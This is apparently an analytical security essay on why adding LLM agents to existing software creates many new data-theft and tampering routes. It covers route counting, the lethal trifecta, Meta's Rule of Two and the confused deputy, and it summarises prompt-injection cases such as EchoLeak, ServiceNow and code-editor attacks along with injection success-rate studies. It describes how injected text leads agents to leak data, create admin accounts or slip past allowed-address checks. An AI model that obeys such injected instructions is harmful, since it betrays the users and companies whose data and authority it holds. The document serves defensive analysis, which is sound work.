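Security engineers may find this description of old software too favorable. Attackers have always found sequences of events that no programmer planned, and features such as spreadsheet macros let outsiders supply instructions long before agents existed. Agents differ from conventional programs in degree. An attacker usually needs a flaw or a scripting feature to make a conventional program do something new. An agent is supposed to choose new sequences of actions, so an attacker can exploit its normal operation.

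A harder objection is that the bookkeeper already combined these permissions. The bookkeeper reads emails from strangers, can open every account and can message anyone, and fraudsters have exploited people in this position for years. If the bookkeeper counts as part of the system, the agent may not create any new route from a stranger to the company's data.

This objection is largely right about the routes, but it leaves out how hard they are to use. A bookkeeper would probably find it odd if a customer's note asked for other customers' balances, and would be unlikely to type those balances into the address of an image. An attacker also can't test the note on a copy of the bookkeeper first. The argument therefore depends on agents being easier to steer than the people whose access they share. That seems true of the products in the published attacks, but it could change with future models.

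### What the conclusion can claim

The earlier judgements "no longer hold" only in the sense that they have lost their support. The premises don't show that the judgements are false. A flaw that was harmless before the agent was added may still be harmless, but someone has to check, because the old judgement depended on conditions that have changed.

This argument applies in principle to any new feature, even a button, because each one changes the conditions in which existing features operate. No company reassesses its whole product whenever it adds a button, but a button usually adds only one connection between two known parts, which a reviewer can check in an afternoon. An agent with broad permissions can add a great many connections at once.

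### Counting the routes

We can see how many by drawing the product as a graph. Each part is a point, and an arrow from one part to another means the first can influence the second. A customer's email has an arrow to the agent because the agent reads it. Arrows run both ways between the agent and the customer records, because the agent's request affects which records come back and the records affect what the agent does next. A path is a chain of arrows from one part to another, and it may pass through the same part twice.

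Adding an arrow can create new paths, but it can't remove existing ones, because the arrows that make up those paths are still there. To remove a path, someone has to remove one of its arrows or put a check on one.

Siu and colleagues use a similar graph, in which an arrow means permission to "access or influence". They point out that the graph corresponds to the access controls already found in databases and operating systems. A company may therefore already have much of the information it needs to draw such a graph.

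Suppose the accounting program takes in text from outsiders in six ways, such as emails, invoice notes and supplier documents. It has five stores of private data, including bank details and payroll, and four outbound channels, including email and image requests. A route for stealing data needs one of each, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible routes.

The program's old code joined only three of the 120 combinations of input, store and channel, including the chat window that emailed invoices. An unrestricted agent could join all 120. It needs only 15 permissions, one for each input, store and channel, and an administrator who approved them one at a time might find each reasonable.

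| What the agent can use | Possible routes through the agent |
|---|---|
| All inputs, stores and channels | 120 |
| One input fewer | 100 |
| One store fewer | 96 |
| One channel fewer | 90 |
| Only one outbound channel | 30 |
| No outbound channel | 0 |

The three old routes through the program's own code remain in every row. Removing a channel has the largest effect here only because there are fewer channels than inputs or stores. In a different product, removing an input might have a larger effect.

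A possible route is a working exploit only if the attacker can get text into the input, the model acts on it, the store contains something worth stealing, and the attacker can receive what leaves through the channel. Many of the 120 routes would fail at one of these points. For example, an email channel that can reach only the company's own staff is of little use to an outsider.

The number of routes can't be converted directly into a probability either. If each route had a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be about 3% for three routes and 70% for 120. But all 120 pass through the same agent, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the chance would still be 1%. The true figure for 120 routes would normally be between 1% and 70%, and nobody has measured it for a real product.

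A checkpoint, such as a person who approves outgoing messages or a program that blocks unfamiliar addresses, can break a route without removing the connection. One checkpoint on each of the four channels would cover all 120 routes if the list of channels was complete and the agent could not avoid or deceive the checkpoints. In EchoLeak, the attackers used an address that Copilot's web page already allowed, so the browser's check did not stop them.

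### Secure systems that fail when joined

The underlying idea is much older than language models. In the 1980s, Daryl McCullough of Odyssey Research Associates studied computers that handle both secret and public information. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report he co-wrote for the US Air Force, gives an example of two systems that are each secure alone but leak when connected.

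The example defines security strictly. A system is secure if nothing a user with low clearance sees lets them rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

A hypothetical program sends and receives secret messages and, when it stops, publicly reports whether the total was odd or even. An outsider who sees "odd" learns nothing about how many messages came in, because the program can also send extra secret messages at any time, and one extra message turns odd into even. A second program works the same way, so both meet the definition.

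When the two programs are connected so that each one's secret messages go to the other and both stop counting at the same signal, every message between them adds one to both totals, so the extra messages no longer hide anything. If one program announces "odd" and the other "even", the outsider knows that at least one secret message came from somewhere else, even though neither program has changed or has a bug.

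The leak in this example is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues warn that composition can "turn small information leaks into large leaks". They cite McCullough's earlier work for examples of slightly leaky systems that combine into a very leaky one.

McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes a stronger property, called restrictiveness, which a combined system has if each of its connected parts has it. Roughly, a secret input must not change how the system responds to any later public input. The programs in the example fail this test, because a secret message that arrives just before the stop signal changes the announcement.

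Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) studied non-interference, a related property under which secret inputs have no effect on what a low-clearance user sees. They proved McCullough's conjecture that the property still holds when systems are joined without feedback, meaning that nothing one system sends can come back to affect it. They also found a way to join systems with feedback that preserves the property.

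An agent has feedback by design, because each tool's result goes back to the model, which then chooses another tool. The exception for systems without feedback is therefore unlikely to apply. But the comparison is limited, because these theorems concern exact properties that hardly anyone has proved for commercial software. They refute the general rule that a system is secure if its parts are, but don't show that any particular product with an agent is insecure. McCullough's theorem also shows that some combinations are safe.

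### Attack graphs

Network security researchers reached a similar view through practical work. By about 2000, programs could scan a computer for known flaws, but an intruder might use a flaw on one machine to reach another flaw on a second machine. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) defines an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths through a system that end in the intruder's success. Security teams had been drawing these graphs by hand, which was slow and error-prone.

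*Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints a paper by Oleg Sheyner and colleagues, who wrote software to generate the graphs. Their example had two computers behind a firewall and four kinds of step an intruder could take. One was logging in from a computer that the target already trusted, which regular users also did legitimately.

The software took about five seconds to process the example, which had 101 reachable states. A larger version added two computers, four more kinds of step, several flaws and a more flexible firewall. Its graph had 5,948 points and 68,364 connections, and the software took two hours to produce it. The number of computers had only doubled, to four, but the number of possible combinations had grown far more.

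Sheyner and colleagues also defined precisely what it means for a checkpoint to cover every route. They call a set of steps critical if the intruder cannot reach the goal without using at least one of them, so a defender who prevents every step in the set stops every attack in the graph. Finding the smallest critical set is computationally hard in general, but they describe a quick way to find a usable one.

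The position of a monitor can matter a great deal. In one calculation using arbitrarily chosen probabilities, an intruder had a 20% chance of reaching the goal unnoticed. A monitor on the target computer would reduce this to 16%, and one on the connection between the two computers to 2.5%.

Ou and colleagues built MulVAL, a tool that made the analysis fast enough for large organisations. It combines reports of known flaws with details of each computer and the network, then applies 24 general rules to work out what an attacker could do. It could analyse thousands of machines in seconds. On a real network with hundreds of users, it detected a security policy violation, which the administrators then dealt with.

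Some of MulVAL's rules involve no flaw. Administrators had told the researchers that a widely used file-sharing system contributed to many intrusions, because an attacker who controlled one computer might be able to read files on the server. The file-sharing system was working normally, as were the editor features in the IDEsaster attacks.

However, MulVAL had no rules for flaws that only leaked or altered data, because the public database it relied on did not specify which data. This gap matters for agents, and it means MulVAL would have had no rule for the invoice bug.

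Adding an agent to such a system would raise a further problem, because a MulVAL rule specifies what an attacker gains when certain conditions hold, and nobody can write a reliable rule for what an agent will do after reading a stranger's email. The cautious choice is to assume that the agent might do anything its tools allow, which produces the count of 120 and its false alarms.

### Dangerous sets of phone permissions

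Ordinary users faced the same issue on Android phones. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions when people installed it, and each one could look harmless. As *A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models* noted in 2011, there was no way to convey that some combinations were far more dangerous than the individual permissions.

In 2009, William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel described Kirin, a modified app installer that rejected apps requesting certain combinations of permissions. For example, an app that can detect when a call is in progress, record sound and use the internet could eavesdrop on calls, although many legitimate apps need one or two of those permissions.

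The researchers tried Kirin on 311 popular apps. Five had a dangerous combination of permissions and matching dangerous functions. Another five had a dangerous combination but a plausible use for it. Rules about combinations can therefore find real problems, but in this test they also flagged about as many apps that had a reasonable explanation.

Kirin relied on the fact that an app's permissions limit what it can do, whatever its code contains. An agent's tools limit it in the same way. But a reviewer can probably infer less about likely behaviour from an agent's permissions than from an app's, because an app's code stays the same between updates, while an agent may do something different with every email.

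Kirin checked one app at a time, so it could miss combinations of permissions that arise when apps work together. In 2011, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied these as permission re-delegation, in which an app with a permission performs a task for an app without it. Anthony Lineberry and colleagues had already shown that an app with no permissions could send data out by having the phone's browser open a web address. The user had never allowed that app to use the internet, but the browser had permission and did not check which app had made the request.

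### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. These three capabilities correspond to the stores, inputs and channels in the worked count. If the count of any of these is zero, there are no possible routes.

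The idea is useful because someone can apply it without knowing how a particular attack works. Willison meant it mainly for people who connect tools to an agent themselves, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. A supplier can close the outbound channel in its own product, and most of the suppliers Willison lists did that after researchers reported an attack. But no supplier controls what happens when a user connects one company's email tool to another's web browser. A single tool can also provide all three capabilities. GitHub's official MCP tool could read public bug reports, access private projects and publish changes.

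Willison has little faith in products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, so a high detection rate offers little protection.

One criticism is that the advice rules out too much. Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that people don't appreciate how much it restricts what agents can be used for. Bowley's examples of private data include invoices and customer records, and the examples of untrusted content include customers' emails and supplier documents. An agent for the accounting program would handle all of these every day and would be much less useful if it could not send anything, though that doesn't make the warning wrong.

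The trifecta also covers only data theft, as Willison later acknowledged. In the worked example, removing every outbound channel leaves no routes for theft. But if the agent can still write to all five stores, text from outside can lead to a changed or deleted record in 6 × 5 = 30 ways. For example, a fraudster doesn't need to read any data to have a refund sent to a different bank account.

Reviewers can also easily misjudge whether an agent has the third capability. In EchoLeak, the channel was the employee's browser, so a reviewer who looked only at Copilot's list of tools would have missed it.

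### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta built on Willison's idea four months later. In Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the company advises that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

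Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record, a file or a setting. By including this, Meta covers the fraudulent refund as well as the stolen bank details. Meta says that if a task needs all three properties in a single session, the agent should not act alone. A person should approve its actions, or the designers should use another reliable check.

The name comes partly from a rule that the developers of Google's Chrome browser follow. They avoid combining untrustworthy input, high privileges and a programming language prone to memory errors in the same piece of code.

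Meta gives three hypothetical designs, each of which limits a different property.

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the designers limit the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent visits only addresses returned by trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in isolation without the user's logged-in accounts |
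| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter admits data according to who wrote it, and people review anything it wrongly excludes |

Meta also allows an agent to switch permissions during a session. It could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The designers would also have to stop it from changing those systems, or text from the web could still lead it to alter records.

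#### Whether two properties are safe

Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison praised the rule but objected that an agent that processes untrustworthy inputs and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, not just private ones. An agent without B can change things only where the changes don't matter to the user's security, as in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

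The reply makes the rule consistent, but the rule then depends on knowing which systems are sensitive, and people are often wrong about that with older software. The accounting program's folder of report templates contains no secrets, and few people would have called it sensitive. A designer following the rule in good faith could therefore build an agent that reads strangers' notes and saves files in that folder, and this agent could cause the program to run a stranger's script.

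#### What counts as a session or a trusted input

Meta does not say whether "change state" includes changes to the agent's own memory, which many agents keep between sessions. Siu and colleagues describe attacks in which hostile text enters that memory and affects later tasks. For example, an agent might read a web page in one session, save a note about it, and open the payroll in the next. Each session would appear to have only two of the properties unless the memory was counted as an untrustworthy input.

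Limiting an agent to trusted inputs is also harder than it sounds. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads only messages from people such as close friends, but a friend may forward a stranger's message or lose control of their account.

BodySnatcher shows how an identity check can undermine the rule. ServiceNow's agent could have seemed to have properties B and C but no untrustworthy input, because its instructions appeared to come from an administrator. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that even a valid credential does not establish which actions its holder is authorized to take.

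#### How much weight the rule can bear

Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of the risks "deterministically", meaning that the reduction doesn't depend on how the model behaves. This is true when designers remove one of the three properties, but less so when they keep all three and rely on a person's approval, since people get tired of approving things. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning without thinking, and that some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, will be hard to fit into the rule.

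Meta presents the rule as a supplement to older principles, especially least privilege, under which each program gets only the access it needs. An agent with only two of the properties can still have far more of each than it needs. Willison nonetheless considers the rule the best practical advice available while there is no dependable defence against prompt injection. It is probably most useful early in a design, when tools are easy to remove, and least useful for finding which of a product's old features can make a harmless change harmful.

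## The confused deputy: what the theory explains and what it does not

An agent that saves a customer's script in the report-template folder uses the company's authority for someone who has none. Such a program is called a confused deputy. The term comes from a short paper about a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into code a computer can run.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

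*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging notes. The staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record this in a statistics file in the system's own directory and gave the compiler permission to write to any file there.

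The billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write its debugging notes to that file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed it, and the notes replaced the billing records. Hardy doesn't say whether the customer meant any harm.

Hardy also does not blame the code that wrote the notes. He argues that it was correct at first and "became wrong when we added home files license", his name for the permission to write in the system's directory. The debugging feature was therefore dormant, much like the template folder. Someone would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file to see the danger in advance, and Hardy thinks the remedy would not have been clear even then.

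### Access lists and capabilities

Tymshare's system relied on rules about which programs and users could write to which files. Such rules usually take the form of an access list. The operating system checks the list, finds that the compiler may write to the billing file, and allows the write. The list doesn't record on whose behalf the compiler is writing. Hardy's compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify to the operating system which authority it was using.

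The obvious repairs don't work well. Tymshare could have made the compiler refuse any file in the system's directory, but some people had a legitimate reason to put notes there. It could have limited the compiler to the statistics file, which would have saved the billing records, but a customer could then have named the statistics file and ruined that instead. Tymshare chose to let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but other programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

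Hardy preferred to solve the problem with capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies one object and carries the authority to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would give it one for the file that should receive the notes. A customer who can't write to the billing file would have no capability to pass on, and typing the file's name wouldn't give the compiler access to it.

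Most operating systems already have something similar. *Confused Deputy*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives the example of a file descriptor, a handle to one open file. The slides attribute Tymshare's accident to too much "ambient authority", meaning powers that a program can use without specifying where each came from.

### The formal condition

Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy using R, the set of all permissions in a system. The pair (x, y) is in R if x may access y. An agent that accesses a resource for an authenticated user is a confused deputy when:

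(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. If the agent answers, it has used its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) has a similar definition but adds that the deputy must use the permission because of the user's request. The billing file case meets this condition, since the compiler overwrote the file only because a customer named it.

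Both formal definitions also cover legitimate behavior. Tymshare's customers could not write to the statistics file, but the compiler could, and it did so because a customer had run it. Under the definition in *Proof-of-Continuity*, the compiler was a confused deputy every time it recorded its statistics. Programs often exist to do what their users can't do directly. The accounting program's chat window, for example, reads a database closed to customers in order to send one of them an invoice. Neither definition specifies whose authority the program should use for each step. Siu and colleagues do so in prose, saying that the agent should have acted with the user's permissions.

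The condition also leaves out many attacks on agents. In the code-editor attacks, the developer had permission to change the project's settings. The stranger did not, but was not an authenticated user, so the condition was not met. Siu and colleagues class such attacks as indirect prompt injection, which requires that the instruction come from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action not serve the user's task. A recipe that tells a cooking agent to bake something at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but following it serves the user's task, so it is not an attack.

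Other researchers use the term more broadly. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it whenever injected content causes an agent to use its authority for an attacker: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The difference matters because a remedy for the narrow problem may not help with the broad one.

### How an agent differs from the compiler

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, identify three differences. An agent's decisions depend on the text it reads and vary from run to run. Its authority may pass through several people, programs and companies. The attacker's request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas Hardy's customer had to give the compiler a file name directly.

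Their example could apply to the accounting program. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email from a stranger contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits that the user authorised only reading. The payment service checks the second agent's credential, finds it valid and pays. It has no means of tracing the request back to the stranger's email.

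*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the traditional problem, where it is unclear which principal the deputy serves, with the agent version, where it is unclear what the principal intended. A user who asks for a summary of a web page wants the agent to read the page, and may well want it to follow a link there. The agent can then mistake text on the page for part of the user's request.

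This weakens Hardy's remedy. One part of his compiler wrote statistics and another wrote debugging notes, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. An agent has no separate code for each task, so if it holds one capability for the payroll and another for a customer's mailbox, a stranger's text may cause it to use the payroll one. Explicit capabilities therefore help little unless something outside the model controls when the agent may hold each one.

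### The "inherently confusable" argument

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that prompt injection is more like a confused deputy problem than like SQL injection. SQL injection has a reliable fix because databases handle instructions and data differently. Some processors offer comparable protection by tagging areas of memory with their purpose.

A language model takes in everything as one run of text, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data to enforce. Researchers have trained models to give priority to instructions, marked which passages are data and built detectors for injections. David C regards all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks one. He concludes that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". He suggests that if a company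 can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

The premise describes how models work internally and doesn't establish how often they fail. A bookkeeper also reads instructions and data in the same language, yet rarely follows instructions written on an invoice. A model might learn to distinguish the two well enough to make a mistake only once in a million messages. The argument supports the claim that nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour, which is mostly what David C says. He writes that injection may never be "totally mitigated" and accepts that some techniques make it harder. In one place he says that the risk "can't be mitigated", which is too strong unless he means that nobody can eliminate it.

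### How far training has reduced the risk

Training seems to make a large difference to how easily a model is misled. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models across 41 scenarios. Every model was misled at least once, but the success rate was 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Capability correlated only weakly with robustness, so general ability explains little of that gap.

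The competitors had an easier job than most real attackers because they could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But most scenarios made success harder by requiring the agent's final answer to hide the attack from the user, so a harmful action that the user would have noticed did not count.

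Training may also help models resist new kinds of attack. *GPT-Red* (2026), from OpenAI, describes a model trained to attack other models, which then learn to resist it. Their robustness rose above 50% on several kinds of attack left out of the training. This is good evidence that the models learned more than a list of known tricks, but a model that resists only a little over half of new attacks is too unreliable to control payments.

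Newer models have done better on some tests. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result at the time on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition.

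A low attack success rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

How often a model attempts an injected action also varies with its price. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) compares 27 models on injected requests that pose as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 15 flagship models attempted the unauthorised action in about 19% of trials, and the 12 cheaper models in about 60%. The tests blocked the actions, so these figures measure attempts rather than successful thefts. A supplier that adds an agent to a heavily used product has an obvious reason to choose a cheaper model, and the best published results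 may not apply to that model.

### What a low failure rate means over many attempts

Whether 2% or 0.41% is low enough depends partly on how often attackers can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker can send 100 emails for almost nothing. If each one has an independent 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

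| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.41% | 4% | 34% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance of a breach to about 1% over 100 attempts, the model would have to fail no more than once in 10,000. A company might accept a much higher failure rate if the worst outcome were a misleading summary.

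Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attacks would have reached that level after about eight tries and been practically certain to succeed well before the 200th. Attacks probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded early in others. In the extreme case, a 2% average success rate could mean that attacks always work against 2% of agents and never against the rest, so a hundred attempts on one agent would be no more dangerous than one.

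Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who can see what went wrong will make better attempts. The competition let people learn this way, and successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. Defenders can also learn, by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages or retraining the model.

The calculation also assumes that an attack's success against one victim is independent of its success against the others. If 100 companies use the same agent, an attacker who finds text that works on one copy can send it to all of them, and most of those attempts may succeed. The 87% figure is a good reason to distrust a 2% failure rate, but it is not a forecast for any particular product.

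### Sorting the cases

The four main cases differ in whether anyone misled a deputy at all.

| Case | What went wrong | Was there a confused deputy? |
|---|---|---|
| Code editors | Injected text misled the agent into changing files that the editor acts on | Yes in the broad sense, but not under the formal condition, because the developer could change those files too |
| ServiceNow | The agent obeyed an outsider whom the platform had misidentified as an employee | Only if "user" means the real person and not the account |
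| Google keys | Published keys began to open Gemini | No, because the attacker used the key directly |
| Excel | Microsoft has not published how the flaw involved Copilot | Unknown |

EchoLeak belongs with the code editors, because Copilot searched material that the employee was entitled to read. ForcedLeak also belongs there in the broad sense, though it is unclear from Noma's account whether the agent could access more than the employee using it could.

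The ServiceNow case is hard to classify. The outsider could not create an administrator account, but the agent could, and it did so at the outsider's request, which meets the formal condition for a confused deputy. However, the platform had mistaken the outsider for an administrator before the agent received any instruction, so its records show a request from someone entitled to make it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that developers generally don't train models to question a user's authority. A more suspicious model might have asked why an administrator wanted another administrator account, but it would have had no better evidence of the user's identity than the platform did.

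The problem with Google's keys did not involve a confused deputy, because anyone who had a key could use it directly. *Proof-of-Continuity* writes the privileges that come with a token t as Priv(t), and describes systems in which whoever holds the token may use all of them. For the older keys, Priv(t) grew when someone turned on Gemini, while t stayed the same on a public web page. Such a key resembles a capability in that possession is enough to use it, but a capability identifies one object, whereas an unrestricted Google key gave access to whatever the project contained.

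The theory therefore explains the code editors best. Hardy's account also describes how a safe feature became dangerous after someone extended a program's authority. The theory doesn't explain flaws caused by a wrong identity or a key with too many permissions, and Microsoft hasn't published enough to show whether it applies to the Excel flaw.

### What the proposed remedies would have stopped

Surapani and colleagues accept that training reduces how often models propose unauthorised actions, but regard it as a first filter. They want a check outside the model to decide which actions to allow, because training can't guarantee how a model will respond to every attack and leaves no record of why the system allowed an action. Designers disagree about what that check should look at.

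#### Acting with the user's rights

Under the simplest rule, the agent can do only what its current user can do. This solves the salaries example completely, because the personnel database would refuse the request.

It is not certain that the rule would have stopped any of the four main cases. The developers' own rights covered the project files, and ServiceNow's agent already depended on the permissions of whoever it identified as the user. The attackers in the Google case did not use an agent. If the Zero Day Initiative's reviewer was right that the Excel flaw exposed only what the logged-on user could read, the rule would not have helped in that case either.

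David C endorses a stricter version, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. After reading one customer's note, the accounting agent could still look up that customer's balance but nobody else's. A coding agent that had read a stranger's bug report could no longer change the project. This would have stopped the code-editor attacks that began with a stranger's text, but it would also have stopped the agent from fixing the bug. An agent that had read notes from three customers would have only the rights all three shared, which might be none.

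#### Authority limited to the task

Another approach gives the agent only the authority its current task requires. *DelegateGuard* (2026) does this with capabilities tied to a purpose. Its tests and proofs indicate that the method can stop an agent from sending data to unapproved destinations, expanding its own authority, or using revoked authority.

*DelegateGuard* also proves that if a destination is both authorised and visible to outsiders, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can prevent a leak through it. The accounting agent has to email customers, and an attacker may be a customer. A monitor that checks only the address will allow the email whether it contains one balance or 500. EchoLeak used this kind of gap when it sent data through the Teams service.

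Many agents don't have even a basic check of this sort by default. Mellafe Zuvic examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has. None of them, by default, checked the details of each request against a fixed rule before running it, so an agent with a refund tool could also choose the amount or the recipient. (The "capability" in the study's title means access to a tool, which is not Hardy's sense of the word.)

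Mellafe Zuvic built a checker that compares each request with the operator's list of approved accounts and spending limits, which the model can't alter. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that learned from each refusal. The tests also exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which had let a malformed amount past the spending limit. Such checkers are ordinary software, so they need testing too.

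For the code editors, such a limit would have worked if it had kept the agent out of every file that could trigger an editor feature. Doing that depends on the same incomplete lists that suppliers have been extending since 2025. At ServiceNow, a limit based on the user's request would have failed because the impostor asked the agent to create an account. A fixed rule against the agent creating administrators would have stopped Costello's demonstration. Restricting each Google key to Maps would have prevented the old keys from opening Gemini, but that is an ordinary use of least privilege, unrelated to the confused deputy.

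#### Separating control from data

CaMeL is the most direct attempt to supply the separation that David C says models lack. He credits it to Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, and calls their 2025 paper one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

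Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a reminder to go to every customer who is late paying, unless the customer has promised a date. The first model writes a plan to list the unpaid invoices, look for a promised date in each customer's note and, if there is none, send a reminder to the address on file. The second model reads the notes and returns only dates. An instruction in a note to send other customers' balances has no effect on the plan, which contains no step for sending them. A policy could also require that every recipient's address come from the company's own records.

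CaMeL limits what untrusted text can control but doesn't ensure that the text is true, so a dishonest customer could still get the second model to return a false date and avoid a reminder.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in tests on AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks and attacks, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which considers its use in companies, identifies a problem with the plans, which are written in a restricted form of Python. Some of the features they inherit from Python make it difficult to verify in advance where a plan will send data.

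CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. In coding, the steps often aren't known, since a developer may ask an agent to fix whatever a bug report describes, and the agent has to read the report before it can plan. CaMeL could have blocked the code-editor attacks by not letting a stranger's text determine which files to change, but it might also have blocked much of the agent's legitimate work. It could have stopped EchoLeak if CaMeL's designers had treated an image address in an answer as an outgoing request. It would not have stopped the ServiceNow attack, because the first model would have received the impostor's words as the user's trusted request, and it has no bearing on Google's keys.

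Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies Hardy's approach from the user's request through to the final tool. Adding the approach to an existing product may also be harder than building it into a new one. Hardy warned that some systems which added capabilities to traditional access rules "suffered more from the combined disadvantages than benefitted from the combined advantages". A company that adds an agent to a 15-year-old accounting program will usually have to work with the access rules it already has.

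## Who should fix the flaw, and how it should be scored

Suppose the accounting program has an online help desk where anyone can send a query and staff write private notes on each one. An old flaw lets a skilled outsider get past a filter and read or alter a few of those notes, but only after a staff member merges the query with an earlier one. For years the worst result was a garbled note. The supplier then adds an agent that treats staff notes as instructions and can read or change every account.

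The help desk's maintainers could repair the flaw, or the agent's developers could restrict the agent. Whoever connected the agent to the help desk could add a check between them, and the customer could change a setting. Each of them can reasonably argue that someone else should do the work.

### Where the fault lies

The argument for blaming the old flaw is that the code was always wrong. The supplier never meant to let outsiders write in staff notes, and the mistake stayed harmless largely by luck. A fix to the code also keeps working whatever the supplier adds next, and programmers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test a model's response to every possible message.

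But fixing one flaw leaves the agent able to exploit the next. Microsoft closed the route EchoLeak used to get data out of Copilot, and a year later Varonis found another through Bing. Some dangerous features, such as the template folder that runs scripts, aren't bugs that a programmer can fix.

Someone who blames the agent can answer that the help desk was safe enough until the agent arrived. The agent's developers gave it power over every account, even though they should have known that nobody can guarantee how a model will respond to hostile text. Taking that power away would protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. It would also stop the agent from recording payments, which may be why the customer bought it, and it would do nothing about attacks that bypass the agent, such as using old Google keys to open Gemini.

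Perhaps neither the help desk nor the agent is at fault. A bug that lets an outsider garble a note is a small problem by itself, and an agent can reasonably follow staff notes if only staff can write them. The harm became possible when someone connected the two, so the fix belongs in the connection, where a check could confirm who wrote each note. Both would remain useful with that check in place.

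Someone has to be responsible for such a check. Microsoft makes both Excel and Copilot, so it could hardly expect anyone else to fix the Excel flaw. Responsibility is less clear for Antigravity, Google's code editor with built-in agents. Google built it on code licensed from Windsurf, which had built its own editor on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, before the licensing deal. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that Antigravity still had them, though Rehberger, as an outsider, couldn't tell why.

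Suppliers can also fairly argue that only the customer knows what data an agent will reach and how much risk is acceptable. Some precautions are possible only for the customer. For example, Willison advises developers to give coding agents credentials only for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that anyone who steals them gains little.

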